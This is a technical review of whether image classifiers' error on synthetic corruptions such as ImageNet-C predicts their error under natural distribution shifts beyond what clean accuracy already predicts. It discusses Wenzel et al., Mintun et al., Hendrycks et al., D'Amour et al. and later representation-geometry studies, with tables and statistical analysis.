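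Pooling the tasks instead would have been misleading, as the DeiT figures in the table show. Across the ten tasks, DeiT's clean error and natural-shift error have a Pearson correlation of 0.81. This correlation compares one architecture with itself, so it cannot help anyone choose between two networks. It reflects only that cell images are hard to classify from any source and car interiors are easier.

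For each pair, Wenzel and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts natural-shift error from clean error. To find out what another measure adds to clean error, they calculate the rank correlation between that measure and the line's residuals, then average the correlations in the same way.

### What corruption error added

The main results are these average correlations:

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
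|---|---|
| Clean error and natural-shift error | 0.49 |
| Corruption error and natural-shift error | 0.44 |
| Clean error and corruption error | 0.68 |
| Corruption error and natural-shift error, after adjusting for clean error | 0.01 |

On its own, corruption error appears to predict natural-shift error nearly as well as clean error does, but its score is practically zero after adjusting for clean error. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that corruption error adds no information about natural-shift error beyond what clean error provides.

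But the first three numbers seem to suggest something slightly different. If they came from a single sample of networks, the partial correlation between corruption error and natural-shift error, controlling for clean error, would be

$$\frac{0.44 - 0.49\times 0.68}{\sqrt{(1-0.49^2)(1-0.68^2)}} = \frac{0.107}{0.639} \approx 0.17.$$

Corruption error would then raise the share of variation explained from about 24% to 26%. This figure can differ from 0.01 for three reasons.

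The simplest explanation is that Wenzel and colleagues remove clean error from natural-shift error but not from corruption error, which lowers the result. With the same three correlations, adjusting only natural-shift error would give 0.12 instead of 0.17.

Averaging can account for the rest, because the partial correlation of an average can differ from the average of the partial correlations, as two invented pairs show.

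| | Clean and natural-shift error | Clean and corruption error | Corruption and natural-shift error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Second pair | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

In each pair, the last correlation is the product of the other two, so corruption error adds nothing. But the averages match the published ones, and applying the formula to them again gives 0.17. The real pairs may well differ this much. In DomainNet, the networks fall along clear rising lines. In SVIRO, most have clean errors of a few per cent, so their ranking by clean error depends partly on chance and may correlate only weakly with anything else.

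The third reason is that the method combines a linear fit to the errors with a rank correlation. Suppose natural-shift error rises two points for each point of clean error among well-trained networks. A few badly trained networks, with errors close to chance on both test sets, could flatten the fitted line. The residuals of the well-trained networks would then still rise with clean error, so corruption error would correlate with them even if it added no information beyond clean error. In another dataset, the badly trained networks might steepen the line and lower the score.

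Wenzel and colleagues don't report adjusted scores for individual pairs, so it is unclear how much each reason contributes. But the choice between 0.17 and 0.01 makes little practical difference. If natural-shift errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, a partial correlation of 0.17 would reduce the typical prediction error from about 8.7 points to 8.6.

The result is also more informative than a similar one on ImageNetV2 would be. An average correlation of 0.49 leaves much of the variation unexplained in many of the pairs, and corruption error does not explain it.

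Clean error is a better predictor when the choice is between architectures in general. Averaged over all tasks, the clean and natural-shift errors of the nine architectures have a Pearson correlation of 0.95. Even so, the Vision Transformer and ResNet-50 both have an average clean error of 12.4%, while their natural-shift errors are 38.4% and 40.6%.

Adversarial error, the share of mistakes on images altered slightly to fool the network, correlates strongly with corruption error, but clean error fully accounts for its relation to natural-shift error. A network's original accuracy on ImageNet is more useful because it was among the strongest predictors of natural-shift error after adjusting for clean error, and it is usually published with the network. Robustness to the common natural shifts of ImageNet added little predictive power beyond that accuracy.

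### A factor for natural shifts

Wenzel and colleagues also looked for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could account for all their measures at once. They made a table with one row for each network fine-tuned on a full dataset and one column for each of 16 measures. The measures were error, log-likelihood (how much probability the network gave to the correct class), calibration and others, on clean, corrupted and shifted images. Factor analysis approximates each standardised column $c_i$ as a weighted sum,

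$$c_i \approx \lambda_{i1}f_1 + \lambda_{i2}f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{ik}f_k,$$

in which the weights $\lambda$, called loadings, show how strongly each factor $f$ is present in that measure.

They kept four factors. Error and log-likelihood on all three kinds of images load heavily on the first, as does adversarial error. Almost every measure on naturally shifted images loads heavily on the second, while the other measures hardly load on it. The last two factors mainly reflect calibration and demographic disparity, which is how much a network's predictions differ between groups of images. Corruption error loads heavily on the first factor and hardly at all on the second, so its loadings look much like those of clean error.

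This supports the adjusted scores, but it is weaker evidence. The table combines networks from all 36 datasets, and Wenzel and colleagues do not describe any correction for how hard each dataset is. The first factor may therefore partly reflect how hard the datasets are, and the factor specific to natural shifts may partly reflect how much the datasets within a task differ. For example, DeiT has similar clean errors on VLCS and Terra Incognita, but its natural-shift errors are 33% and 66%. Comparing networks on clean or corrupted images could not predict a difference that comes from the datasets themselves.

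### Where corruption error had room to help

The patterns in the first table show where a second measure could be useful. When the pattern is a clear rising line, as in DomainNet and Office-Home, clean error already ranks the networks in nearly the right order. When the line is flat, as in some of the Terra Incognita pairs, every network does badly on the shifted pictures and they differ little in performance.

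A second measure can add the most to clean accuracy when the plot of shifted accuracy against clean accuracy forms a vertical band. This happens in SVIRO and Camelyon17, where networks with almost the same clean accuracy have very different accuracies on the shifted pictures. The order of the networks seems largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. Wenzel and colleagues use this to argue against the explanation that the clean test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, because the same networks should then do best on all of the shifted datasets. The changing order also makes it unlikely that any general measure of robustness, including an average over corruptions, could identify the best network for every shifted dataset.

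They never saw networks with better clean accuracy do consistently worse on shifted pictures. They therefore advise developers who want lower natural-shift error to concentrate on lowering clean error. Teney and colleagues dispute this advice. Besides their experiments on Camelyon17, they trained networks on five more datasets with several methods and ten random seeds, and recorded clean and shifted accuracy after every pass through the data. On four of the five datasets, they found some cases where one accuracy rose as the other fell. These four included Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. Clean and shifted accuracy often peaked at different stages of training.

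Teney and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards any feature that helps on the clean data, even one that is misleading on shifted data. They prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature can lower clean error and raise natural-shift error. This is a good reason not to rely on clean error alone, but it doesn't show that corruption error is a better predictor. Blurring a photograph of a bird leaves the background in place, so a network that relies on the background could still do well on the corrupted images. Teney and colleagues did not report corruption error.

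### Two exceptions

Corruption error predicted natural-shift error better for networks trained on artificial pictures and tested on real ones than for networks trained on real pictures and tested on artificial ones. One possible reason is that clean drawings lack the noise, blur and uneven lighting of photographs, and the corruptions add something similar. But each direction has only 12 pairs, from three tasks, and the correlations aren't adjusted for clean error, which might account for the difference.

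The exception for calibration is better supported. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Wenzel and colleagues sort the predictions into ten bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}(b)$.

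Of all the measures, calibration carried over worst from clean to shifted images. Calibration on corrupted images predicted calibration under a natural shift significantly better than calibration on clean images did. A hospital that passes uncertain scans to a doctor, for example, needs to know whether the network's confidence will be as reliable after a change of scanner. Testing on corrupted scans could help with this, even if it doesn't improve the prediction of how many mistakes the network will make.

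### Using one natural shift to predict another

The best predictor was error on held-out shifted data, which are labelled pictures from other natural shifts in the same task. For a network trained on DomainNet's photographs and tested on its sketches, the held-out error is the average over clip art, infographics, paintings and quick drawings. It predicted natural-shift error better than clean error did and added significant information after the adjustment. Wenzel and colleagues call it the most reliable of the methods they considered for choosing a model, and advise against using corrupted images instead.

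This also helps explain why corruption error fails. Held-out data can predict differences that clean error leaves unexplained, so at least some of them are real differences between networks rather than chance, and the corruptions do not capture them.

Error on the shifted test set may have been unusually easy to predict from the held-out data, however. In SVIRO, a network is trained on one car and tested on a second, and the held-out data comes from eight other cars, all produced by the same kind of simulation. Developers rarely have labelled data so similar to the shift they are worried about. The four tasks from WILDS have only one shifted test set each, so this result comes from the other six tasks.

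Evidence from other settings is less favourable. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned language models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They measured accuracy on the original task and on seven shifted test sets at several points during training. They then used a flexible curve to remove the part of each shifted accuracy that the original accuracy predicted, and correlated the remainders between test sets. The remainders for two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations were no stronger for larger models. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on one shifted set and 49.7%, about the level of guessing, on another.

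Boglioni and colleagues compared stages in the training of one model, whereas Wenzel and colleagues compared finished networks. Stages of the same run may differ less from each other than finished networks do, in which case chance would account for more of the variation. The result still shows that one shifted test set cannot be assumed to substitute for another.

Held-out data can be a slightly worse guide for choosing models than clean data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a known shape in a colour it never had during training. Models chosen by their accuracy on one held-out combination had a test accuracy 9.97 points below the best possible choice, on average, compared with 9.26 points for models chosen by ordinary validation accuracy. A single combination may have been too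 narrow a sample.

### How far the result reaches

All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and one also on a larger version of it. They may therefore share tendencies, such as a reliance on texture, that make their corruption errors more alike than those of networks trained in different ways. The theory suggests that corruption error adds the least predictive value beyond clean error in such a collection.

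Wenzel and colleagues trained each configuration only once, because repeats with other random seeds would have taken too much compute. Their results therefore mix chance differences between training runs with the effects of architecture and settings. This matters most in the vertical bands, where clean accuracy barely varies and a new seed alone might move a network up or down.

A score of 0.01 could also be an average of positive and negative values that cancel out. The study reports only unadjusted correlations for each task and gives no confidence interval for the 0.01. If the adjusted scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 between tasks, the average of ten tasks would have a standard error of about 0.06. That would be too imprecise to distinguish 0.01 reliably from the 0.12 calculated above, but it would rule out a large average effect.

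The study's corruption score also combines all 17 corruptions. Among ready-made ImageNet classifiers, brightness changes predicted some natural shifts far better than noise did, and the same could be true here. Staining differences between hospitals, for instance, resemble colour changes more than they resemble snow. The study shows that the usual average is redundant with clean error for a typical shift, but it doesn't settle whether a corruption chosen to match a particular shift would also be redundant.

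The augmentation experiments do not show whether lowering corruption error reduces error on naturally shifted images. RandAugment and AugMix generally reduced errors on clean, corrupted and shifted images, especially when training data were scarce. Since clean error fell too, lower corruption error may have contributed little to the improvement on shifted images.

### Measures of representation geometry

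More recent work looks for better predictors inside the network. Just before its final decision, a classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, which can be treated as a point in space. Several studies from 2026 measure the shape of the clouds these points form and report strong correlations with performance on new data. Unlike held-out error, these measures need no shifted pictures. To add to clean error, though, they would have to improve predictions after controlling for it, which corruption error failed to do. None of the image results described below controls for clean error.

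In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) come closest, because they compare networks with similar clean accuracy. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various settings and kept clean accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network, trained a new final layer to recognise different classes, and measured its accuracy. Two geometric measures predicted accuracy on the new classes much better than clean accuracy did. One is effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which pictures of the same class vary. The other is utility, which falls when a network squeezes a class together more than it needs to separate it from the others.

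The study also tested the measures on 20 ImageNet architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The geometric measures picked the better set for a new task in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), whereas clean accuracy was right only 37% of the time. Clean accuracy did badly because it always favors the newer weights, and the older weights were usually better for the new tasks. The geometric measures were right only slightly more often than a rule of always choosing the older weights, which would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%).

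New classes are also a different problem from a natural shift, where the classes stay the same and the network is not trained further. When Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the original classes, clean accuracy was usually the best predictor. This agrees with the close relation between clean error and corruption error in the fine-tuned networks.

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, keep the classes the same but compare stages of training. They connect each picture's representation to its nearest neighbours in the same class and measure the complexity of the resulting network of links. Across the stages, this complexity had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on a new collection of CIFAR-10-style photographs. The length of the representation vectors, a much simpler measure,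 had a slightly stronger correlation of −0.91. But clean accuracy, which also tends to rise during training, is not among the predictors they compare.

The study's test of model selection has the same weakness. The complexity measure correctly selected the last stage of training, which had 89.75% accuracy on the new photographs, but always using the finished network would have given the same result. The combined score, which adds a second geometric measure, selected an earlier stage with 86.25% accuracy.

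Other studies control for the size of the network instead of its clean error. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) covers 260 networks and finds that those with lower-dimensional representations tend to be more accurate. Among the 255 networks with a known number of parameters, the rank correlation between dimension and accuracy, controlling for that number, was −0.67 on ImageNet but only −0.02 on Places-365, a collection of scenes. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a partial correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the effective dimension of a network's output, again controlling for size. The correlations have opposite signs, perhaps because the two studies define dimension differently. Both studies measure ordinary test accuracy, so neither result shows whether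 geometry helps predict robustness once that accuracy is known.

A study of language models makes the more relevant comparison. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models and examined the matrix that converts a model's final representation into scores for the next word. They measured its effective rank,

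$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Bigr),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th singular value in the total. The effective rank is high when the matrix uses many directions about equally.

The best models often had a high effective rank, but models with nearly the same loss on ordinary text could have very different ranks. Loss on text from a different source, such as computer code, closely followed loss on ordinary text and had no consistent relation to effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trace much of the variation in rank to training settings. For example, larger batches consistently raised the rank without reliably improving the model.

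## Experiments that change training and watch both kinds of error

To find out whether lowering corruption error also lowers natural-shift error, a researcher trains the same architecture twice on the same images, changes one thing in the second run, and tests both networks on clean, corrupted and naturally shifted images. Comparing existing networks cannot answer this question. If the change lowers corruption error and leaves clean error almost unchanged, clean error cannot explain a difference in natural-shift error between the two networks.

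Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on saturation changes. Under those changes it lost only 1 point of accuracy, while a baseline network lost 12. But it gained almost nothing on ImageNetV2, and on video it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the baseline.

Another ResNet-50 was trained on images corrupted with Gaussian noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression together. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from the baseline's 42.1% to 51.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 72.7%. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose from −0.36 to 0.05 points. That gain was smaller than the differences between ordinary ResNet-50s and far too small to make up for the lost clean accuracy, so the network was less accurate on ImageNetV2 than the baseline.

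When a change in training lowers both errors, the interpretation is harder, because it may have lowered each of them separately.

### Distortions that resemble the test

Since the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C may not be used in training, most methods distort the training images in other ways. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that these distortions may still resemble the test corruptions. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on random mixtures of simple changes, excluding motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Training with geometric changes, such as shifting the picture sideways, lowered the error considerably, but colour changes did not. The mixtures sometimes laid several shifted copies of a picture on top of each other, which looks much like motion blur.

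To measure this kind of resemblance, they start from a network trained without special distortions. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of numbers in its last hidden layer for picture $x$. They describe a transformation $t$, such as a blur, by how far it moves these numbers on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\right].$$

Two transformations are similar if they move the numbers in similar ways, even if they change individual pixels differently. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

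$$d = \min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\right\|,$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of the distortions that the scheme produces and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. The distance is small if even one sampled distortion resembles the corruption.

They use the closest distortion rather than the average because a network needs few relevant examples. In one test, they trained networks on impulse noise and motion blur mixed in varying proportions. Error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. The distance between the average distortion and the average corruption grew steadily as the share of noisy images fell, so it was a poor guide to the error.

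The main experiment used nine simple image changes, five geometric and four affecting colour. Each subset of the nine was a training scheme, giving $2^9 = 512$ schemes. Mintun and colleagues trained a model with each scheme and compared the scheme's distance to a corruption with the model's error on that corruption. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary pictures that the features represent it badly.

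Published methods mostly followed the same pattern. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images. It was close to the noise corruptions and to frosted-glass blur, which acts rather like noise because it shuffles neighbouring pixels.

Laugros and colleagues measured a related kind of overlap by training on one corruption and testing on another. The minimal sample distance can be computed without such training, so researchers could use it to identify in advance which benchmark results to distrust.

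### A second corruption benchmark

If a method does well because its distortions resemble ImageNet-C, the improvement should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, without using results from the methods under test. The ten include sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, and concentric waves. They chose severities that make the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary ResNet-50.

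The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50s. The last two columns show how many points each method gained over ordinary training.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
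| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Learned noise (ANT) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are almost level on ImageNet-C, yet AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian only an eighth. (The last three networks came ready-made, with somewhat different training settings, so their gains over the baseline are less exact.)

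The gains also varied widely across the corruptions in the new set. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut error by 31 points under one kind of patterned noise but by little more than 2 under dark sparkles. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have only matched ordinary training.

Five other networks, whose robustness comes mainly from their architecture or from extra data, did not show this pattern. Their errors ranged from 1.1 points lower on ImageNet-C to 3.4 points lower on the new set. ImageNet-C therefore seems to be a fairer test of networks trained without heavy augmentation. A low ImageNet-C error is harder to interpret when training included distortions similar to the test corruptions, even if the exact corruptions were left out.

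Mintun and colleagues recommend using some types of corruption for tuning and very different types for the final test. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for tuning would not meet this standard, because they resemble the other 15.

None of these tests used a natural shift. But if robustness to one set of corruptions carries over so unevenly to another of equal difficulty, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to every change in real photographs.

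### DeepAugment, AugMix and real pictures

The best experimental evidence in favour of corruption error comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Hendrycks and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 and changed its training or its architecture. One training method, AugMix, applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of colours. Another, DeepAugment, passes each training picture through an image-to-image network, such as one built to sharpen images. Random changes to that network's weights and internal signals, such as setting some to zero or reversing their sign, produce strange textures and colours but leave the object recognisable. The classifier trains on both the distorted pictures and the originals.

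They tested the networks on the renditions in ImageNet-R. They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs of 100 ImageNet classes from Flickr by searching for each class name with the word "blurry". In the table, mCE is the ImageNet-C error score, scaled so that AlexNet gets 100, and synthetic blur is the average error over the four blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | ImageNet-R error | Synthetic blur error | Real blur error |
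|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 63.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| With speckle noise | 24.2% | 68.3 | 62.1% | 62% | 56.9% |
| With style transfer | 25.4% | 69.3 | 58.5% | 61% | 56.7% |
| With AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 58.9% | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 57.8% | 55% | 54.2% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 53.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Pretrained on 21,000 classes | 22.4% | 65.8 | 62.8% | 59% | 54.8% |
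| With self-attention layers | 22.4% | 70.0 | 63.2% | 62% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 21.7% | 69.3 | 58.7% | 58% | 54.3% |
| With adversarial training | 46.2% | 94.0 | 68.6% | 74% | 71.6% |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix raised clean error slightly but cut error by 20 points on synthetic blur, 7 points on real blur and almost 11 points on ImageNet-R. Clean error would have predicted no improvement on either natural shift.

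The other rows support this for blur. Without the adversarially trained network, whose clean error is far from the rest, real blur error has a correlation of 0.94 with synthetic blur error but only 0.25 with clean error. The partial correlation between the two blur errors, controlling for clean error, is 0.97. This is one of the clearest cases in which corruption error adds information. The result does not depend on the most robust network either, since the correlation between the blur errors is still 0.92 without it.

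The type of corruption seems to matter. Across the same nine networks, the score for Gaussian noise correlates with real blur error at 0.59. Training on speckle noise lowered the Gaussian noise score from 80 to 51 but reduced real blur error by less than 2 points. For each point that synthetic blur error falls, error on real photographs falls by about a third of a point. The exact figures are uncertain because the sample is small, with nine networks and 1,000 photographs.

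The evidence for ImageNet-R is good but less consistent. The correlation between mCE and ImageNet-R error is 0.82 across the nine networks, and 0.84 after controlling for clean error on the same 200 classes. Without the network trained on both DeepAugment and AugMix, the simple correlation falls to 0.61, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only eight networks.

Networks with similar mCE can differ by several points in ImageNet-R error. Pretraining on 21,000 classes and training with AugMix lead to nearly the same clean error and mCE, but AugMix lowers ImageNet-R error by 5.0 points and the pretraining by only 1.1. The network trained with style transfer has an mCE of 69.3 and the one with self-attention layers has an mCE of 70.0, but the style-transfer network's ImageNet-R error is nearly 5 points lower, despite its higher clean error.

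Style transfer repaints training photographs in the styles of artworks, and ImageNet-R contains art. Mintun and colleagues found a resemblance between training distortions and test corruptions, which may therefore extend to natural shifts. If so, methods such as DeepAugment and style transfer lower ImageNet-R error because they change textures much as real renditions do. Their lower corruption error would be another effect of the same training.

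Hendrycks and colleagues go further and call their findings "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. The results justify this for blur and, to some extent, for renditions, and they refute the claim that methods aimed at synthetic robustness never help on real data.

### The same networks in a larger comparison

Taori and colleagues added the DeepAugment networks and ImageNet-R to their collection to compare the networks with the trend among standard models. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, and a larger ResNeXt-101 trained the same way had 11.2. Almost the whole gain therefore remains after adjusting for clean accuracy.

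DeepAugment showed no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two augmentations raised the ResNeXt-101's accuracy on corrupted images by 16 points, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by only 0.6. On the central frames of the video collections, DeepAugment did about as well as training on several corruptions at once.

On ImageNet-C itself, the ResNet-50 trained with the augmentations had an effective robustness of 14.2 points, slightly more than the 13.3 points of the network trained directly on four of the corruptions. According to Mintun and colleagues' results, much of the augmentations' advantage would disappear under less familiar corruptions.

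Networks trained to resist attacks can become robust to the renditions in ImageNet-R without becoming accurate on corrupted images. One of them, whose architecture also filters noise from its internal features, had the highest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues report for a network trained without extra data, at 22.7 points. Its accuracy on the renditions was also 5.7 points higher than that of the same network without the intervention. Yet networks of this kind classify only 36% to 41% of corrupted images correctly, no better than an ordinary ResNet-50. This helps explain why corruption robustness predicts effective robustness on ImageNet-R much better among networks with other interventions than across the whole collection.

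### Where the gains vanish

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested shifts that leave texture largely unchanged. For one, they trained networks to recognise 20 types of business, using 200,000 Street View pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. They then tested the networks on new pictures from the same countries and on pictures from France.

| Training | Clean error | Error in France |
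|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 59.1% |

Every network's error on French shopfronts was about twice its clean error, and the five networks ranked almost the same on both. DeepAugment had the best ImageNet-C score of any single augmentation but did worse than ordinary training on the French shopfronts. French shops differ in their architecture and storefront design, and training on distorted textures doesn't expose a network to either difference.

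The changes of camera and year were much milder. They raised the ordinary network's error by at most 1.4 points, which left little for any augmentation to improve.

The results were similar for photographs of clothing, where the shifts involved the size of the garment, the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. DeepAugment raised mean average precision (higher is better) from 77.6 to 79.7 on ordinary test pictures and from 55.1 to 56.3 under the shifts. Other methods also improved both scores, but none did substantially better under the shifts than its improved ordinary score would explain.

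One method erased random rectangles from the training pictures to imitate hidden garments. On heavily hidden garments, it raised the score from 41.2 to 42.6, but style transfer raised it to 43.2. Training on an artificial distortion that seems to match a real shift is therefore not always the best way to prepare a model for that shift.

These experiments agree with the two-feature model, in which robustness to noise on one feature does little to predict robustness to a shift that damages another. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the similarity between corruptions and real changes could also explain why Hendrycks and colleagues and Taori and colleagues reached different conclusions. The two teams used different synthetic and real test sets, and robustness may carry over only where a corruption resembles the real change. Mintun and colleagues did not measure those similarities, but their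 account would predict the gains on blur and renditions and the failure on shopfronts.

### Changing only the random seed

A network's starting weights and the order of its training images are random, so retraining with a new random seed produces a different network with almost the same clean accuracy. Comparing such networks therefore removes nearly all of the effect of clean error.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their seeds. They also took one much larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times, varying the seed and how they set the initial weights for fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracies, with standard deviations in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest severity.

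| Test | ResNet-50 | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Among the ResNet-50s, clean accuracy hardly varied, but accuracy on pixelated images varied more than 20 times as much. Sampling error on 50,000 images is about 0.2 points, so nearly all of the variation on pixelated images is real. Corruption error therefore contains much information that clean error does not.

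D'Amour and colleagues compared 50 ResNet-50s and found that accuracy under one corruption was only weakly correlated with clean accuracy or with accuracy under another corruption. For example, a network that did better than the others on pixelation did not reliably do better on contrast. All the 95% confidence intervals included zero, so no measured correlation can have been larger than about 0.28.

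These figures limit how useful accuracy on corrupted images could be for choosing seeds that do well on ObjectNet, though they do not settle whether the two are linked. Accuracy on ObjectNet has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points among the ResNet-50s. Even if accuracy on pixelated images predicted it perfectly, choosing the best of the 50 would typically gain about half a point. For the larger network, choosing with a perfect predictor would gain about 1 point. Clean accuracy had some predictive value for that network. Its rank correlation with ObjectNet accuracy was 0.47, compared with 0.22 for the ResNet-50s.

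Models with similar overall accuracy can give different answers on many individual images. On average, pairs of the ResNet-50s disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes.

Some of the variation between seeds is luck with a particular test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, shows how to remove it. If a network's mistakes on different pictures were independent, the variance of its error rate on $n$ pictures would be

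$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of training runs that get picture $i$ wrong. Any variance beyond this indicates a difference that would persist on new pictures from the same source.

Jordan applied the method to 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with identical settings. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.03 points on ordinary ImageNet images, 0.07 on ImageNetV2 and 0.26 on ImageNet-Sketch. Networks that differ only by seed therefore show almost no variation on ImageNetV2 for a second measure to predict. They vary slightly more on ImageNet-Sketch, where the true accuracies of two runs will usually be within about 0.7 points of each other. If other networks behave similarly, the gains of 5 to 11 points that AugMix and DeepAugment brought on ImageNet-R are far too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

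### Two training methods at nearly equal clean accuracy

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, tested whether corruption and natural-shift results agree when two different methods reach similar clean accuracy. He trained three groups of small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. One group started from the weights of a pretrained teacher and continued training. Another started from random weights and learned the classes while also learning to copy the teacher's attention maps, which record how much each patch of a picture draws on the others. The third started from random weights and had no teacher.

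Ponnock divides accuracy on shifted images by clean accuracy. Each natural-shift figure below is the mean of this ratio over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2. All rows come from the first of three seeds.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Natural-shift ratio | ImageNet-C ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, no teacher | 85.0% | 0.420 | 0.722 |
| Copying attention, stopped early | 82.5% | 0.437 | 0.645 |
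| Copying attention, full schedule | 88.5% | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 89.2% | 0.494 | 0.755 |

Clean error, corruption error and natural-shift error all fell when the attention-copying network trained for its full 300 passes through the data instead of stopping near pass 145. Among stages of the same run, both corruption error and clean error would therefore have looked like good predictors of natural-shift error.

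Changing the training method can affect robustness to corruption and to natural shifts differently. After full training, the network that copied attention and the one that started from the teacher's weights differ by less than a point in clean accuracy and by 0.004 in the natural-shift ratio, but by 0.048 in the ImageNet-C ratio. Compared with the network that had no teacher, the one that copied attention keeps more of its accuracy under natural shifts but less under corruption.

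Ponnock also compared the two teacher-based methods at matching clean accuracies, using networks saved during training. At the highest accuracy that both methods reached, the natural-shift ratios differed by no more than 0.005 for any of the three seeds. The averages hide some differences between test sets. Starting from the teacher's weights was better on ImageNet-A for every seed, and copying attention was better on ImageNet-R.

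There is less evidence on corruptions, because Ponnock's ImageNet-C tests included only one network trained without a teacher and only one that started from the teacher's weights. The three fully trained networks that copied attention had ImageNet-C ratios between 0.707 and 0.712, so a difference of more than 0.04 is probably not due to the seed alone. Ponnock suggests that the corruptions may interact differently with the distortions used in training, but does not explain the disagreement.

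## Natural shifts that resemble the corruptions: weather, blur and background noise

Corruption error should be most useful when the artificial corruption resembles the change a network will meet in practice. Error under artificial blur predicted error on real blurry photographs far better than clean error did. Bad weather on the road offers a similar test, because the standard corruptions include fog, snow and frost. A substitute for real data would also be valuable here, because some kinds of bad weather are rare in driving datasets. *Time To Shine* (Rothmeier, 2024) reports that Cityscapes, a widely used set of street photographs, contains no fog, rain or snow, and that only 0.2% of the images in BDD100K, a much larger driving collection, show fog.

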